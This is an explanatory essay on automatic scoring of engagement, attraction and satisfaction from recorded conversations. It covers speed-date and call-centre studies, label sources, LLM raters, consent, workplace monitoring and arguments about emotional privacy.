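# Automatic scoring of engagement, attraction and satisfaction from recorded conversations: consent, surveillance, misuse and safeguards

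## How a recorded conversation becomes a score

Conversation scoring uses software to turn a recording of people talking into a number for how engaged, attracted or satisfied one of them was. The number is an *interaction score*, and the person it describes is the *scored person*, who may have had no part in making the recording or asking for the score. Researchers were fitting speed daters with audio recorders for this purpose by 2005, and they began studying the voices of call-centre clients even earlier. Until recently, only a research team or a software company could produce a score. Now a person with a phone can get one for last night's date, which is a large part of why people argue about whether to allow it.

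### What engagement, attraction and satisfaction mean

Engagement, attraction and satisfaction are not emotions in the way anger is. A typology by the psychologist Klaus Scherer helps explain the difference, and *Detecting friendly, flirtatious, awkward, and assertive speech in speed-dates* (Ranganath, Jurafsky and McFarland, 2013) builds on it. In this typology, an emotion such as anger is a brief reaction, involving most of the body's systems, to an event that matters to the person. An *interpersonal stance* is the manner someone takes toward another person in one encounter, such as warm or distant. An *attitude*, such as liking, loving or desiring, lasts longer and is directed at a person or thing.

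Attraction is an attitude in this scheme, and flirting is a stance. Either can occur without the other, so software that detects flirting measures something related to attraction rather than attraction itself. Researchers who want to measure attraction usually ask people about it. Ranganath and colleagues summarise two earlier studies. One team asked speed daters whether they were romantically interested in their partner, and the other counted a couple as a match if both wanted to meet again. *Enhancing Impression Change Prediction in Speed Dating Simulations Based on Speakers' Personalities* (2025) used a finer method, in which ten Japanese daters reviewed recordings of their own dates and answered 13 questions from a love scale, entering a new answer whenever their feelings changed. Of roughly 15,200 utterances, 287 raised the score, 155 lowered it, and the other 97% left it unchanged,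 whereas anger rises and falls quickly.

Engagement has no settled definition. *Explorations in engagement for humans and robots*, an early source, treats it as the process by which people start, maintain and end their sense of connection with each other. *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J* (2024) quotes the psychologist Isabella Poggi, who defines it as the value a participant places on being with the other person and continuing the interaction. In the call-centre study *End-to-End Continuous Speech Emotion Recognition…* (2023), Feng and Devillers had raters judge each speaker's interest and willingness to help solve the problem. In a study of practice job interviews, *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015), Naim, Tanveer and colleagues asked raters whether the candidate "used engaging tone". The word therefore covers a process between two people,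 a private valuation, cooperative behaviour and a way of speaking. A client who wants to hang up but patiently spells out a booking reference is cooperating while placing little value on continuing the call. An engaged speaker can also be angry, for example when arguing for a refund.

Satisfaction is a judgment of something specific, such as a service, an outcome or a product. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), raters scored people's pleasure or displeasure with Amazon's voice assistant separately from how positive they sounded in general. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, describes a customer who wrote a few civil messages about a stuck refund, thanked the agent, and then rated the contact 1 out of 5 as "too convoluted". A language model separately estimated the customer's tone and satisfaction in 70,450 support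 conversations on a fundraising platform, and the two estimates differed 44% of the time.

The standard list of basic emotions (happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust) also fits these conversations badly. Feng and Devillers found that callers to a travel agency mostly expressed emotions such as impatience, worry, relief, stress, gratitude, anger and surprise.

### One speed date, from recorder to result

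In 2005, graduate students at an American university went on about 1,100 four-minute speed dates in a large, noisy hall divided into cubicles. Everyone wore an audio recorder on a shoulder sash. *It's Not You, it's Me* (Ranganath, Jurafsky and McFarland, 2009) includes one of these dates, between a man labelled Male 101 and a woman labelled Female 127.

Each date was recorded on two tracks, one from each sash. A transcription service then typed out the words and marked laughter, filled pauses, overlaps and the start and end of each turn. A typical date had about 812 words over 93 turns.

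The software then computed *features*, which are measurable properties of the recording written as numbers. For each speaker, these included the lowest, highest and average pitch of every turn, the loudness, the length of turns and the rate of speech. The software also counted questions, laughs, restarts, appreciative remarks such as "Oh, great", and words of particular kinds ("you", "we", swearing, food, sex). There was no camera, so it could not use gaze or posture. To score one speaker, it also used the other person's behaviour. For instance, the woman's laughter and higher pitch helped it identify men who said they had been flirting.

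The researchers also needed *labels*, the ratings that a model learns to reproduce. After each date, both people rated from 1 to 10 how often they had flirted and how often the other person had. Male 101 gave himself an 8 and his date, Female 127, a 7. She gave both of them a 1.

The researchers trained only on the clearest cases, using the top tenth of ratings as examples of flirting and the bottom tenth as examples of its absence. They then fitted a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples based on their features. They did this separately for speakers' ratings of themselves and their partners' ratings of them. The same speech can get opposite labels depending on whose rating is used. Male 101 rated himself as flirting strongly during his four minutes of speech, but his date gave him the lowest possible rating.

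The trained model takes the features of a date and scores it as flirting or not flirting. The score did not affect the daters in the study, because the organisers passed on e-mail addresses when both daters reported liking each other. But a dating service could rank matches by such a score, and a dater could use it to decide whether to call.

### One customer call

A call to the French business-travel agency that Feng and Devillers studied goes through the same steps with different tools. Client and agent share a single low-quality audio channel, so software first has to work out who is speaking when. Errors are common enough at this step that raters had instructions to discard files with serious ones, since a mix-up would attribute the agent's voice to the client. The researchers also shortened every silence over three seconds to one second. Most long silences occurred while an agent looked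 something up, but the researchers note that silence can also convey feeling.

Two psychology students, aged 20 and 22, supplied the labels. They listened to the whole call and rated the client's satisfaction and both speakers' engagement from 0 to 10, so the call's satisfaction score is their estimate. Then they listened to the client's speech again while moving a joystick sideways to show how pleasant or unpleasant the client's state seemed, and up or down to show how calm or agitated it seemed. Software recorded the joystick's position twice a second.

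Feng and Devillers gave a neural network the raw sound rather than a list of computed features, so training determined which properties of the sound it used. Their network learned to predict the joystick traces, and a satisfaction model would learn to predict the 0-to-10 ratings in the same way. The intended use is feedback "to agents or supervisors for monitoring purposes", so a supervisor would receive a score of how a client felt as information about the agent.

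### Video, and what training aims at

A camera adds gaze, facial movement and posture. Ordinary software measures where the eyes point relative to the camera. Tran, Sen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are you really looking at me?* that this does not reveal whether someone is making eye contact unless the other person's position is also known. They assume that people in conversation look at each other a good deal, so they take the spot where gaze directions cluster to be the partner's face. They tried this method on recordings that included speed dates.

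*Semantic-Enhanced Sparse Temporal Modeling for Dynamic Engagement Estimation in Multimodal Interactions* (Yu, Ghazali and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won a 2026 engagement-scoring competition. The system takes in both people's voices, faces and body positions. For most of the competition's conversations, it returns an engagement score for every frame of video, 25 a second, to match labels that run from 0 to 1.

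Training such a model means adjusting it until its outputs resemble the labels. Yu and colleagues measure the resemblance with the concordance correlation coefficient. If *x* is the model's output and *y* the label, it is

ρ = 2σ_xy / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

where σ_xy is the covariance of the two (how far they rise and fall together), σ_x² and σ_y² are their variances (how spread out each is), and μ_x and μ_y are their averages. A perfect match gives 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the measure punishes a model for being off in level. Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of 0.8 on a five-point scale and a model puts everyone in exactly the right order but a full point too high. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, while ρ is 1.28 / 2.28, or about 0.56.

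Every term in the formula refers to the model's outputs or to the labels. The formula reflects what the scored person felt only as far as the labels do, so it matters a great deal who supplied them.

### Three sources of labels

The scored person can supply the label, as Male 101 did and as customers do when they answer a satisfaction survey. For *Inter-Stance* (2026), a collection of recorded two-person conversations, participants afterwards rated the strongest engagement they had felt in each conversation, from none to intense. The partner can also supply the label, as Female 127 did, or outside observers can supply it from the recording.

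Observers are popular because they are cheap and can rate everything. They can also seem the more neutral choice. Naim and colleagues had ratings from the two careers counsellors who ran their practice interviews, but didn't use them because the counsellors had met each student twice and given feedback in between, which could have biased their judgement. Instead they used ratings from nine online workers, who could pause and replay the video. They had chosen these workers from a pool of 25 by how well each agreed with the counsellors on five test videos, so the workers were not fully independent of the counsellors.

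These sources disagree, sometimes badly. Across the 2005 speed dates, Ranganath and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between how much people said they had flirted and how much their partners said they had, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For friendliness it was 0.05. People's ratings of their partners closely tracked their ratings of themselves, with a correlation of 0.73 for flirting. Male 101, who thought both of them were flirting, and Female 127, who thought neither was, fit this usual pattern. The researchers suggest that four minutes is too short to read someone else's intentions, so people fall back on their own.

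Outside observers are not flirting themselves, so they cannot project that onto the speakers, but they have less information than the participants. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service messages, agreement between the emotions participants reported and those observers assigned was about 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Observers can also disagree with each other. Feng and Devillers' two students agreed fairly well on how pleasant the clients' state was (0.62 on average) but much less well on the agents' (0.29). This may be partly because agents are paid to sound pleasant, though the researchers do not say so.

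An observer and a participant can disagree about satisfaction and both be right, because they may be judging different things that are both called satisfaction. Hong and Potteiger work for a company that sells this kind of analysis. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as an observer to estimate customers' satisfaction from support transcripts. They then read all 83 chats in which its estimate differed from the customer's own rating by at least two points out of five. When the model's rating was higher, the assistant had usually been polite and fluent but never did what the customer wanted. One customer asked where to buy a product, got general guidance, and gave a 1 where the model had given a 4. When the model's rating was lower, the problem had usually gone unsolved, but the customer was happy with how the company had handled it.

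The best source for a score depends on what is being scored. For attraction, it is the person's own report, since the attraction is theirs, though people can hide or misjudge it. The client is a better judge than the agent of whether the agent came across as friendly. A score's label should therefore name both the state and the source, as in "engagement, as two students heard it", which is a narrower claim than "engagement".

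### When general-purpose models took over the judging

The speed-date system needed a thousand recorded dates, professional transcripts and scorecards from every participant, and it could detect only flirting and three other conversational styles among American graduate students. Scoring satisfaction in phone calls would have meant repeating the whole process with new data.

General-purpose models removed most of that work. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in a Japanese drugstore between shoppers and a small robot through which a human operator spoke. Three people watched the videos and rated each shopper's rapport with the robot on an eight-item questionnaire. The researchers then gave much the same instructions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, told each to act as an outside rater, and averaged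 the eight answers. Using only transcripts and with no training on the task, all three produced scores that correlated more closely with the human ratings than did the scores from models the team had trained for the purpose. The section on validity discusses how much such figures prove. Gemini could also take the audio and video.

A user can now change what the software looks for by rewriting a sentence. Ding, Bühler and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRIMA* that when the behaviours of interest change, models that handle images and text together need only new written descriptions. *Love First, Know Later* (2025) uses a very short prompt to have a language model act as a relationship psychologist and rate a couple's compatibility from 0 to 10, considering signs of mutual attraction among other things. The study used simulated dates, but the prompt would work just as well on a transcript of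 a real one. A phone can record and transcribe a dinner, and any chatbot will rate the couple from the transcript.

Specialist systems still exist. Yu and colleagues' competition-winning system uses a general Google model to summarise each stretch of conversation and feeds the result into a network trained on engagement labels. But training is now optional, and so are the labels. Builders of the older systems had to collect ratings from people, which gave them something to check the scores against. Someone who pastes in a transcript and asks "was she into me?" has chosen the state, the scale and the observer with that question, but can check the answer only with the woman herself.

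General models also score the conversations of people who never gave a rating. Customers had rated 537 of the 8,880 support conversations that Hong and Potteiger analysed, and the model assigned satisfaction scores to the rest as well.

### Who is involved, and what each of them agreed to

Four roles matter for the rest of the argument: who records, who is scored, who sees the score, and who bears the consequences. One person may hold several roles, and the combination varies a good deal between cases.

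| | Records | Is scored | Sees the score | Bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-date study | Researchers, with both daters' knowledge | Both daters | Researchers | Nobody, directly |
| Customer call | The employer | The client, the agent or both | Supervisors, sometimes the agent | Mostly the agent |
| Date scored by phone | One dater | Usually the other dater | The dater who recorded | Both, but the scored person may never learn why |

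When a commercial model scores a conversation over the internet, the company that runs the model also receives the conversation. A client or a date who is being recorded is unlikely to think of that company.

Whether this kind of scoring is acceptable depends largely on consent, and both research ethics and data-protection law attach conditions to it. Valid consent is *informed*, meaning that the person knows what the software will infer, who will get the result and what may follow from it. It is also *specific*, or limited to a stated purpose, and *freely given*, so that the person could refuse without suffering for it. Finally, it is *revocable*, which is hard to honour fully because deleting a recording does not make a supervisor forget a score or undo the training of a model that has already used it.

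A scored conversation involves at least three things to consent to: the conversation, the recording and the score. Someone who agrees to dinner agrees to talk to one person, who will remember the evening imperfectly. Agreeing to be recorded means accepting a permanent copy that others can replay. Agreeing to be scored means letting software attach a statement about your feelings to your name, even though you never made that statement. The familiar announcement that a call "may be recorded" mentions the recording but not the score.

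People in the study by Naim and colleagues did treat such permissions separately. Ninety students took part in the practice interviews for $50 each and a chance to have their CVs sent to employers. Of these, 69 gave researchers permission to use their videos and 21 did not.

Sakuramoto and colleagues ask anyone who deploys rapport scoring to give clear notice, use proper consent procedures, and never base a decision about a person on the score alone. But the scored person's consent does not cover the other speaker, whose behaviour can also affect the score. The flirting detector used the woman's laughter to score the man, and the engagement system of Yu and colleagues uses the partner's face and voice to score the participant. A dater who wants a score only for their own behaviour, to find out whether they seemed bored, would still be giving the software a recording of the other person.

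## The case for allowing conversations to be scored

People judge each other's interest and mood with or without software. A supervisor who has heard four of an agent's calls has formed a view of the agent, and a dater guesses on the way home how the evening went. One argument for allowing interaction scores is that a ban would not stop these judgments but would remove one possible check on them.

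Supporters disagree about how freely employers should use the scores. Alex Pentland, an MIT professor who chaired a company that analysed workplaces with wearable sensors, is among the more permissive. In *The New Science of Building Great Teams* (2012), Pentland imagined a company's entire staff wearing sensor badges for long periods, so that managers could find patterns for everything from team building to performance reviews. Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, would allow much less. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Granger distinguishes "listening", which employers disclose and report only for groups, from "monitoring", which is often secret and often ends in punishment. Granger also wants employers to show that they act on ordinary surveys before they start analysing what staff write to each other.

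Supporters of either view can draw on five arguments. Some would justify scoring named individuals, while others would justify only calculating a team's average or recording the user alone.

### A measured score against a manager's impression

People often misread each other. In the 2005 speed dates, daters' ratings of how much their partners had flirted barely matched the partners' own reports. Smiles can also be misread, because people smile when they are frustrated as well as when they are pleased. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Hoque showed that the way a smile develops over time can help software tell the two kinds apart, in some cases better than people can.

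At work, someone can miss a promotion because a manager misread them. A manager's feeling that an agent "doesn't connect with customers" may rest on a handful of calls and on how well the manager and agent get on, and the agent has little to dispute. Software can apply one rule to every call. An agent with a low score could ask which calls produced it, and the employer could check whether scores run lower for older staff or people with a regional accent, which it can't do with impressions that managers never wrote down.

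Naim and colleagues trained models to predict how people would rate students in mock interviews, based on each student's face, voice and words. The 69 students who released their videos had each sat two interviews, which made 138 recordings averaging just under five minutes. Nine online workers rated the recordings, and the researchers averaged the ratings, giving more weight to workers whom an algorithm estimated to be more reliable. The models' predictions correlated with this average at 0.75 or higher for engagement, excitement and friendliness, and above 0.65 for overall performance. Most job candidates are now judged by one or two interviewers. An employer with such a model could get something close to a nine-person panel's opinion of every candidate.

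The main objection is that a panel's ratings are opinions, and a model trained to copy them will also copy their flaws. Naim and colleagues' models gave higher scores to students who spoke fluently, smiled, avoided filler words and said "we" more than "I". All the students were native English speakers at one university, so the results don't show how the models would score an applicant who pauses to find a word in a second language.

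An example in the paper shows the problem, though the researchers use it for another purpose. They invent two students, John and Matt, who each describe leading a robot-building project. John speaks loudly, clearly and excitedly, and says his team was wonderful. Matt says "umm", looks away, and explains that his team did almost nothing until the last moment, when he stepped in and got the project finished. The researchers expect most people to find John more engaging, and they are surely right. But Matt describes the harder job of leading, and an employer who ranked the two by engagement would miss that.

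Defenders can reply that John would probably fool a human interviewer too. At least with the models in this study, anyone can look up which features raise a score and argue about them, while no interviewer can supply such a list. This reply is good for simple statistical models but weaker for a chatbot reading a transcript, because the chatbot's explanation of a rating may not describe how it arrived at it.

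Naim and colleagues used ratings of social and behavioural skills only, and they note that a manager hiring for a particular job might disagree with those ratings. Showing that scores are fairer than managers would require comparing both with a third measure, such as later job performance. Until that is done, the argument supports trying scores as a check on managers more than it supports replacing them. The argument also depends on scoring named individuals, because an appraisal assesses a particular person.

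### Feedback that teaches social skills

Many people would like to be better at conversation but have nobody to practise with. Tanaka, Saga and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Validation of Automated Social Skills Training* that professional trainers are expensive and scarce. Practising with friends can be embarrassing. With software, someone can get the same introduction wrong twenty times without having to do it in front of a friend.

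The trial closest to dating tested LISSA, a virtual character from the University of Rochester that talks with the user and gives feedback on nonverbal behaviour during and after the conversation. According to the laboratory's own summary, ROC HCI's *LISSA*, the researchers randomly assigned 47 male undergraduates either to practise with LISSA or to a self-help group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to practise might have improved anyway. Tran and colleagues, who later reused the videos, report that before and after the training, each man had four-minute getting-to-know-you conversations with three to five trained female research assistants, who then rated his conversational skill on an established scale.

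The men who had practised with LISSA were significantly better at nodding but only marginally better at eye contact and gestures, and researchers usually use "marginally" for differences too weak to rule out chance. These gains are small, and the women were trained staff scoring skill, so the trial doesn't show whether nodding would help a student get a second date. Tran and colleagues also list the set-up as "Wizard of Oz", meaning a hidden person did part of the software's job. The trial is therefore better evidence that feedback helps than that software could provide it without human help.

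Other studies offer similar but inconclusive support. The interviews that Naim and colleagues analysed came from a randomised test of MACH, a virtual interview coach that Hoque developed. MIT News' *Automated coach could help with social interactions* (2013) reported that the coach proved its value with the 90 students who took part. Tanaka, Iwasaka and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Self-Efficacy and Summary Feedback in Automated Social Skills Training*, found that people felt more confident of their social abilities after using an automated trainer. That confidence has some value, but it isn't the same as being better company. In *A Virtual Conversational Agent for Teens with Autism* (2018), which tested LISSA with autistic teenagers, participants liked getting feedback in private and from something other than a person. Some preferred it to human feedback, and others were sceptical.

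Critics of such coaching worry that people will learn only to raise the software's score. Tran and colleagues' estimates of how long each man looked at his partner correlated at only 0.37 with the partner's rating of his eye contact, so a man who trained himself to raise the software's number might end up staring. The LISSA trial partly answers this worry, because the women across the table rated the men and noticed that their nodding had improved.

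Coaching affects other people least, because the user practises with a virtual partner and nobody else has to consent. It also doesn't need an interaction score in the strict sense. MACH gave students feedback on their behaviour, namely their pauses, speaking rate, pitch and smiles, and did not infer what anyone felt. A ban on scoring engagement or attraction could still allow this kind of feedback.

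### Patterns that surveys miss

Employers mostly learn how staff feel by surveying them once or twice a year. Granger argues that surveys capture only what people consciously report, and that behaviour reveals much more. Jeff Schumann, co-founder of Aware, which analyses workplace messages, argues in CNBC's *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* that an employer can see how people in one region or age group are responding to a new policy while there is still time to change it.

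The best-known evidence comes from a bank's call centre, where some teams did much better than others and the usual performance figures didn't explain why. Pentland's account is better known, but his doctoral student Waber gave a fuller and more cautious one a year earlier. Waber's thesis, *Understanding the Link Between Changes in Social Support and Changes in Outcomes* (2011), describes four teams of about 20 people who wore badges for six weeks. The badges recorded tone of voice, movement and who was facing whom, but not words.

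Waber measured how tightly knit each person's circle was, meaning roughly how much the colleagues they talked to also talked to one another. Among 68 people, those in tighter circles tended to finish calls faster, with a correlation of −0.61 between tightness and average call time. The total time people spent talking to colleagues had almost no correlation with call time (−0.06).

Until then the bank had staggered the 15-minute breaks to keep each team's phones covered. It now gave two of the four teams a shared break. Three months later the researchers used the badges again and found that social circles had become more closely connected, by 0.19 compared with an earlier average of 1.07.

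The effect on productivity is less clear. When Waber wrote, the bank had not released the second round of performance data, so Waber could not check management's forecast that shared breaks would be worth $15 million a year. Pentland then reported that call times had fallen by 8% overall and by more than 20% in the weaker teams. Later accounts, published when Waber was running a business based on the badges, are more favorable. MIT News reported that productivity rose by 15 to 20% and staff turnover fell from 40% to 12%, while Discover gave 15 to 20% as the gap between teams with shared breaks and teams without.

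The first-round figures allow a rough check. In Waber's regression, a rise of 0.19 in tightness goes with calls about ten seconds shorter, or 4% of the 263-second average. An improvement of 8% is therefore about double what we would expect from the tighter circles, and 20% is about five times as much. With only two teams on each side, one good supervisor could account for much of the difference. Still, shared breaks probably help. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Did you know peer interaction improves productivity at work* describes a separate Japanese study in which shared breaks raised the productivity of a struggling call-centre team by 13%.

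Even if the gains were as large as the later accounts claim, they would be odd evidence for scoring conversations. The researchers had expected the way people talked on the phone to predict how quickly they finished calls, but a member of the team explained in Cornerstone OnDemand's *How wearable sensors measure employee happiness and productivity* that it didn't. Pentland reports that "engagement" mattered, but he means how evenly conversation is spread across a team, which doesn't directly measure what any member feels. The remedy was a new break schedule for whole teams, which didn't require knowing how engaged a particular agent had sounded.

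The bank may not have needed badges, either. Waber mentions that its executives already suspected separate breaks were bad for staff. They could have tried shared breaks on two teams and compared call times, which their system logged automatically. Pentland would answer that managers' hunches are often wrong and that the data show which ones. At one software company, the badges showed that the "beer meets" managers held to get people talking had little or no effect, while longer lunch tables, which made strangers sit together, had a large effect.

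The more serious objection is about privacy, because group figures are built from data about individuals. Pentland says that when a team's map shows someone on the margins, the researchers "dig down into their individual badge data". Schumann replies for Aware that its tool for tracking sentiment cannot flag individual names. But TechSpot's *Real-time, AI monitoring at work* points out that the company sells another tool that can identify people in cases the employer classes as extreme risks. An employer that buys both is relying on its own restraint to keep them separate.

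Granger's conditions are meant to provide that restraint, and they fit the evidence well, since the useful findings at the bank were about teams. But he also recommends combining surveys, comments and behavioural data to predict which individual employees will perform well, leave or make an extra effort, and a nervous employer might misuse those predictions. Human Resources Director discusses his advice alongside a lawsuit in which 26 Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but said the case raised "serious questions".

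### Software that looks for bullying managers

In most workplace scoring, managers assess staff, but newer software can also assess managers. Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, describes tools that use language models to search emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment. They weigh tone, context and repeated patterns, whereas older filters looked for forbidden words. They score conduct rather than engagement or satisfaction, but use the same recordings and methods.

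Detecting bullying managers may be the use of scoring that most appeals to its supporters. A bullying manager assigns work and can block promotions, so the employees who know most about the problem have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Dunham that software can follow a manager's messages across years and many subordinates, including exchanges that no colleague would see. An employee with a single nasty email may wonder whether it was a misunderstanding, but software that has read eleven others like it can find the pattern. The problem isn't rare. In an April 2026 Harris poll of more than 1,300 American workers that Dunham cites, six in ten said they had a toxic boss.

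There is little evidence so far that the tools work. Smarsh's *Agentic AI That Surfaces Non-Financial Risks Early*, a vendor's sales page, promises to cut manual review by up to 75%. That figure describes the compliance team's workload and doesn't show how many of the flagged managers had bullied anyone, or how many bullies went unnoticed. To advises buyers to demand those error rates, preferably with outside verification, and to check how they differ between groups of employees. Smarsh (2024) also reported that 66% of British finance and insurance staff support using AI to detect misconduct, but Smarsh sells such software and commissioned or ran the survey for its own publicity.

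To also raises the main objection. A harsh-looking message may be a joke between people who like each other, or a manager setting a reasonable limit. The software also misses anyone who writes politely but shouts in the corridor, and a bully who knows about the tool has every reason to do the same. To would treat a flag as a reason for a person to investigate, never as a finding. This makes a false alarm less harmful, but it only works if the employer follows up. The employment lawyer Tracy Billows tells clients, "Don't open a door you're not prepared to walk through", in Seyfarth's *Bloomberg Quotes Tracy Billows on AI Workplace Monitoring Tools* (2026).

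Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations at Fordham University, thinks staff who trust their employer may believe that the monitoring protects them, while those who don't will feel spied on. Workplaces with the worst managers presumably lack trust already, so the software will probably be least welcome where people need it most. Hurley recommends that senior leaders explain the system face to face and let employees help design it.

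Unlike the call-centre findings, this benefit depends on identifying individuals. An average for the sales department might show a problem, but it won't stop the person responsible. To find that person, the software has to read everyone else's messages, including those of the employees it is supposed to protect.

### Advice about one's own life

The fifth argument is about freedom, and it applies mainly to dating. Adults already describe their dates to friends, show them the messages and ask what "we should do this again" means. Some pay coaches. Much of the advice is bad, but nobody proposes to forbid it. It seems odd to let someone ask a sister who has never met their date but stop them asking a chatbot.

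Similarly, Hoque reports that people with social phobias told him, in effect, that they wanted to practise in their own surroundings, at their own pace and as often as they liked, and to "own their data". For them, privacy is part of what makes the software helpful. A shy person may also accept feedback from a program that they could not bear to hear from a friend.

Having software score a date is harder to justify than asking a friend for advice about it. The friend hears a summary, whereas the software gets the other person's voice and exact words and produces a claim about that person's feelings. People are free to seek advice about their own lives, but it is not obvious that they are free to hand over a recording of someone else to get it.

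In partial reply, defenders can fairly point out that a friend hears one side of the story from someone who may be infatuated or hurt, while a transcript at least includes the other person's words. Trying to work out whether someone likes you is also an ordinary part of dating, and no one needs permission to do it. But these points defend asking the question better than they defend recording the conversation. A dater can get advice from a chatbot by typing in what they remember, much as they would tell a friend. A recording mainly adds the other person's exact words and tone of voice, so any extra accuracy comes from someone who may not know they were being recorded.

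## The case for banning it

Some critics of conversation scoring think the scores are too unreliable to use. Others would object even if the scores were perfectly accurate, because they would expose feelings that people are entitled to keep private. Many critics hold both views and mix them. It helps to separate them because they rest on different evidence and support different laws.

### How far the critics would go

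The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, objected early to software claimed to detect personality, inner feelings or "worker engagement" from people's faces. Its *AI Now Report 2018* stated that no robust evidence supported such claims. Its *2019 AI Now Report* asked regulators to ban the software from important decisions about people's lives, such as hiring, insurance pricing and student grading, and asked companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. Such a ban would presumably cover a promotion that depended on an engagement score, but not a dater who used the software out of private curiosity.

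The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety uses. In *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, urged the Dutch data-protection authority to allow no exceptions. It also argued for a ban in every other setting.

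The philosopher Alexandra Prégent, of Leiden University, once took a similarly firm line. In *Emotion Recognition Software* (Prégent, 2022), she held that states and companies should refrain from monitoring emotions. In her more moderate doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026), she defends a moral right to emotional privacy that strong enough reasons can outweigh.

Katirai (2023), in *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, reviewed 43 works on the subject from the decade to June 2022. Their concerns fell into three groups: unfair results caused by weak science, the sensitivity of data about emotions, and harm in settings such as work, school, healthcare and policing. Katirai concluded that the ethical problems may be insurmountable. Some of the works proposed guidelines instead of a ban, and the most common recommendation was a clearly limited purpose. Because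 Katirai chose works that focused on ethics, the review is a good guide to critics' concerns but can't show how many experts share them.

### The unreliability argument

The objection to bad scores runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision that affects someone's job or opportunities should rest on evidence about the matter being decided.
2. Interaction scores do not reliably measure the engagement, attraction or satisfaction they are named after.
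3. People in authority will nevertheless rely on the scores, and the scored person can seldom challenge them.
4. Decisions based on the scores are therefore arbitrary, and regulators should forbid them.

Most of the critics' evidence for the second premise concerns faces. EPIC cites a review of more than 1,000 studies, which found that people do not reliably make the same facial movements when they feel the same emotion, and that no set of movements belongs to one emotion alone. Prégent repeats an example from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who co-wrote that review. In a close-up photograph taken just after Serena Williams won the 2008 US Open, her mouth is wide open, her eyes are shut tight, and she looks terrified.

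A wider photograph would correct that mistake, but Prégent also notes that no camera can show whether software has identified a feeling correctly. Anyone can look at a picture to check whether software has correctly found a dog in it, but developers can check its judgments of feelings only against people's ratings. When Male 101 and Female 127 disagreed about their flirting, the researchers had no third record to show who was right.

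The review of faces provides little evidence about a language model that reads a transcript, and the section on validity covers the evidence for other inputs. But one EPIC point applies to any input. Software that correctly detects an emotion may not identify its cause. An agent may sound tense because the caller is rude, the computer has frozen or a child is ill at home, and a supervisor who sees only the score may pick the wrong explanation.

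All appraisals contain errors, but critics who call automatic scoring "arbitrary" can point out that its errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. EPIC's lawyers report that software has attributed more negative emotions to Black people than to white people with the same expressions. They also describe an "aggression detector" sold to American schools, which its makers had trained in a Dutch pub district. When the news organisation ProPublica analysed it, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. Workers often don't know that such software is in use, and those who do can rarely find out how it reached its result.

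Supporters reply that managers are biased and hard to challenge too. This is fair, so arguments about the software alone can't justify a ban. Critics also need to show that scores are no better than managers' impressions, or that they make those impressions worse. Katirai found that people tend to treat a computer's output as objective, which is one reason to expect scores to make managers' impressions worse. A manager who vaguely dislikes an agent may hesitate to act on the feeling, but can put a low engagement score in the agent's file as justification.

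Some critics make a harsher argument, comparing the software to phrenology and physiognomy, the discredited practices of reading character from skull shape and facial features. AI Now's researchers made the comparison in 2018, and Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson have since named the modern practice "physiognomic AI". The objection is to more than inaccuracy. Physiognomists used people's bodies to rank them, and by claiming to be scientists they made common prejudices look like discoveries.

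The comparison to treating people's bodies as signs of their worth fits an employer who ranks job candidates by how engaging they look and sound. Such a ranking would count against a candidate who avoids eye contact because of autism. The comparison fits badly when software estimates a customer's satisfaction from the words of a complaint, because the estimate may be wrong but doesn't judge the customer's worth by their body.

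### The intrusion argument

The other argument assumes that the score is right:

1. People need to be able to manage how much of their feelings others can see, because their relationships and social roles depend on it.
2. Software that reliably infers feelings, including from signals people cannot suppress, takes this ability away.
3. Taking it away wrongs people unless there is a strong enough justification.
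4. An employer's wish for more productive staff, or a dater's curiosity, is not a strong enough justification.
5. Scoring people for these purposes therefore wrongs them even when the scores are correct.

The first premise needs the most explanation, because emotional privacy differs from ordinary secrecy. People can keep a salary secret by not mentioning it, but they show feelings involuntarily when they blush, wince or clench their jaws. If emotional privacy meant that nobody could learn what you felt without your permission, every friend who noticed these signs would be violating it.

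Prégent therefore distinguishes *actual* from *standing* emotional privacy. Actual emotional privacy means succeeding in controlling what you reveal at a particular moment, and everyone loses it regularly. Standing emotional privacy is the ability to exercise that control. A blush does not damage this ability, since the person can still laugh it off, explain it or change the subject.

Prégent gives an example about speech. Daniel whispers something delicate to a friend in a café, and the friend repeats it too loudly and a stranger hears. Daniel has lost control of that remark, but he can lower his voice or move to another table. On a later visit, someone drugs his drink and he starts blurting out secrets. He has then lost the ability to control what he says. Prégent thinks fully accurate emotion recognition would similarly take away people's ability to control which feelings they reveal.

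Other people's tact also protects us, and it often consists of ignoring signs of what we feel. In one of Prégent's scenarios, Alfred wears glasses and a watch that track his emotions to help him manage his stress. At a dinner with friends, while one friend's spouse is talking, his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" and two other guests see it. They might have noticed his interest anyway and politely ignored it, but they can hardly ignore a number on a screen. Alfred has done nothing wrong, and without the notification he could have dealt with the attraction privately.

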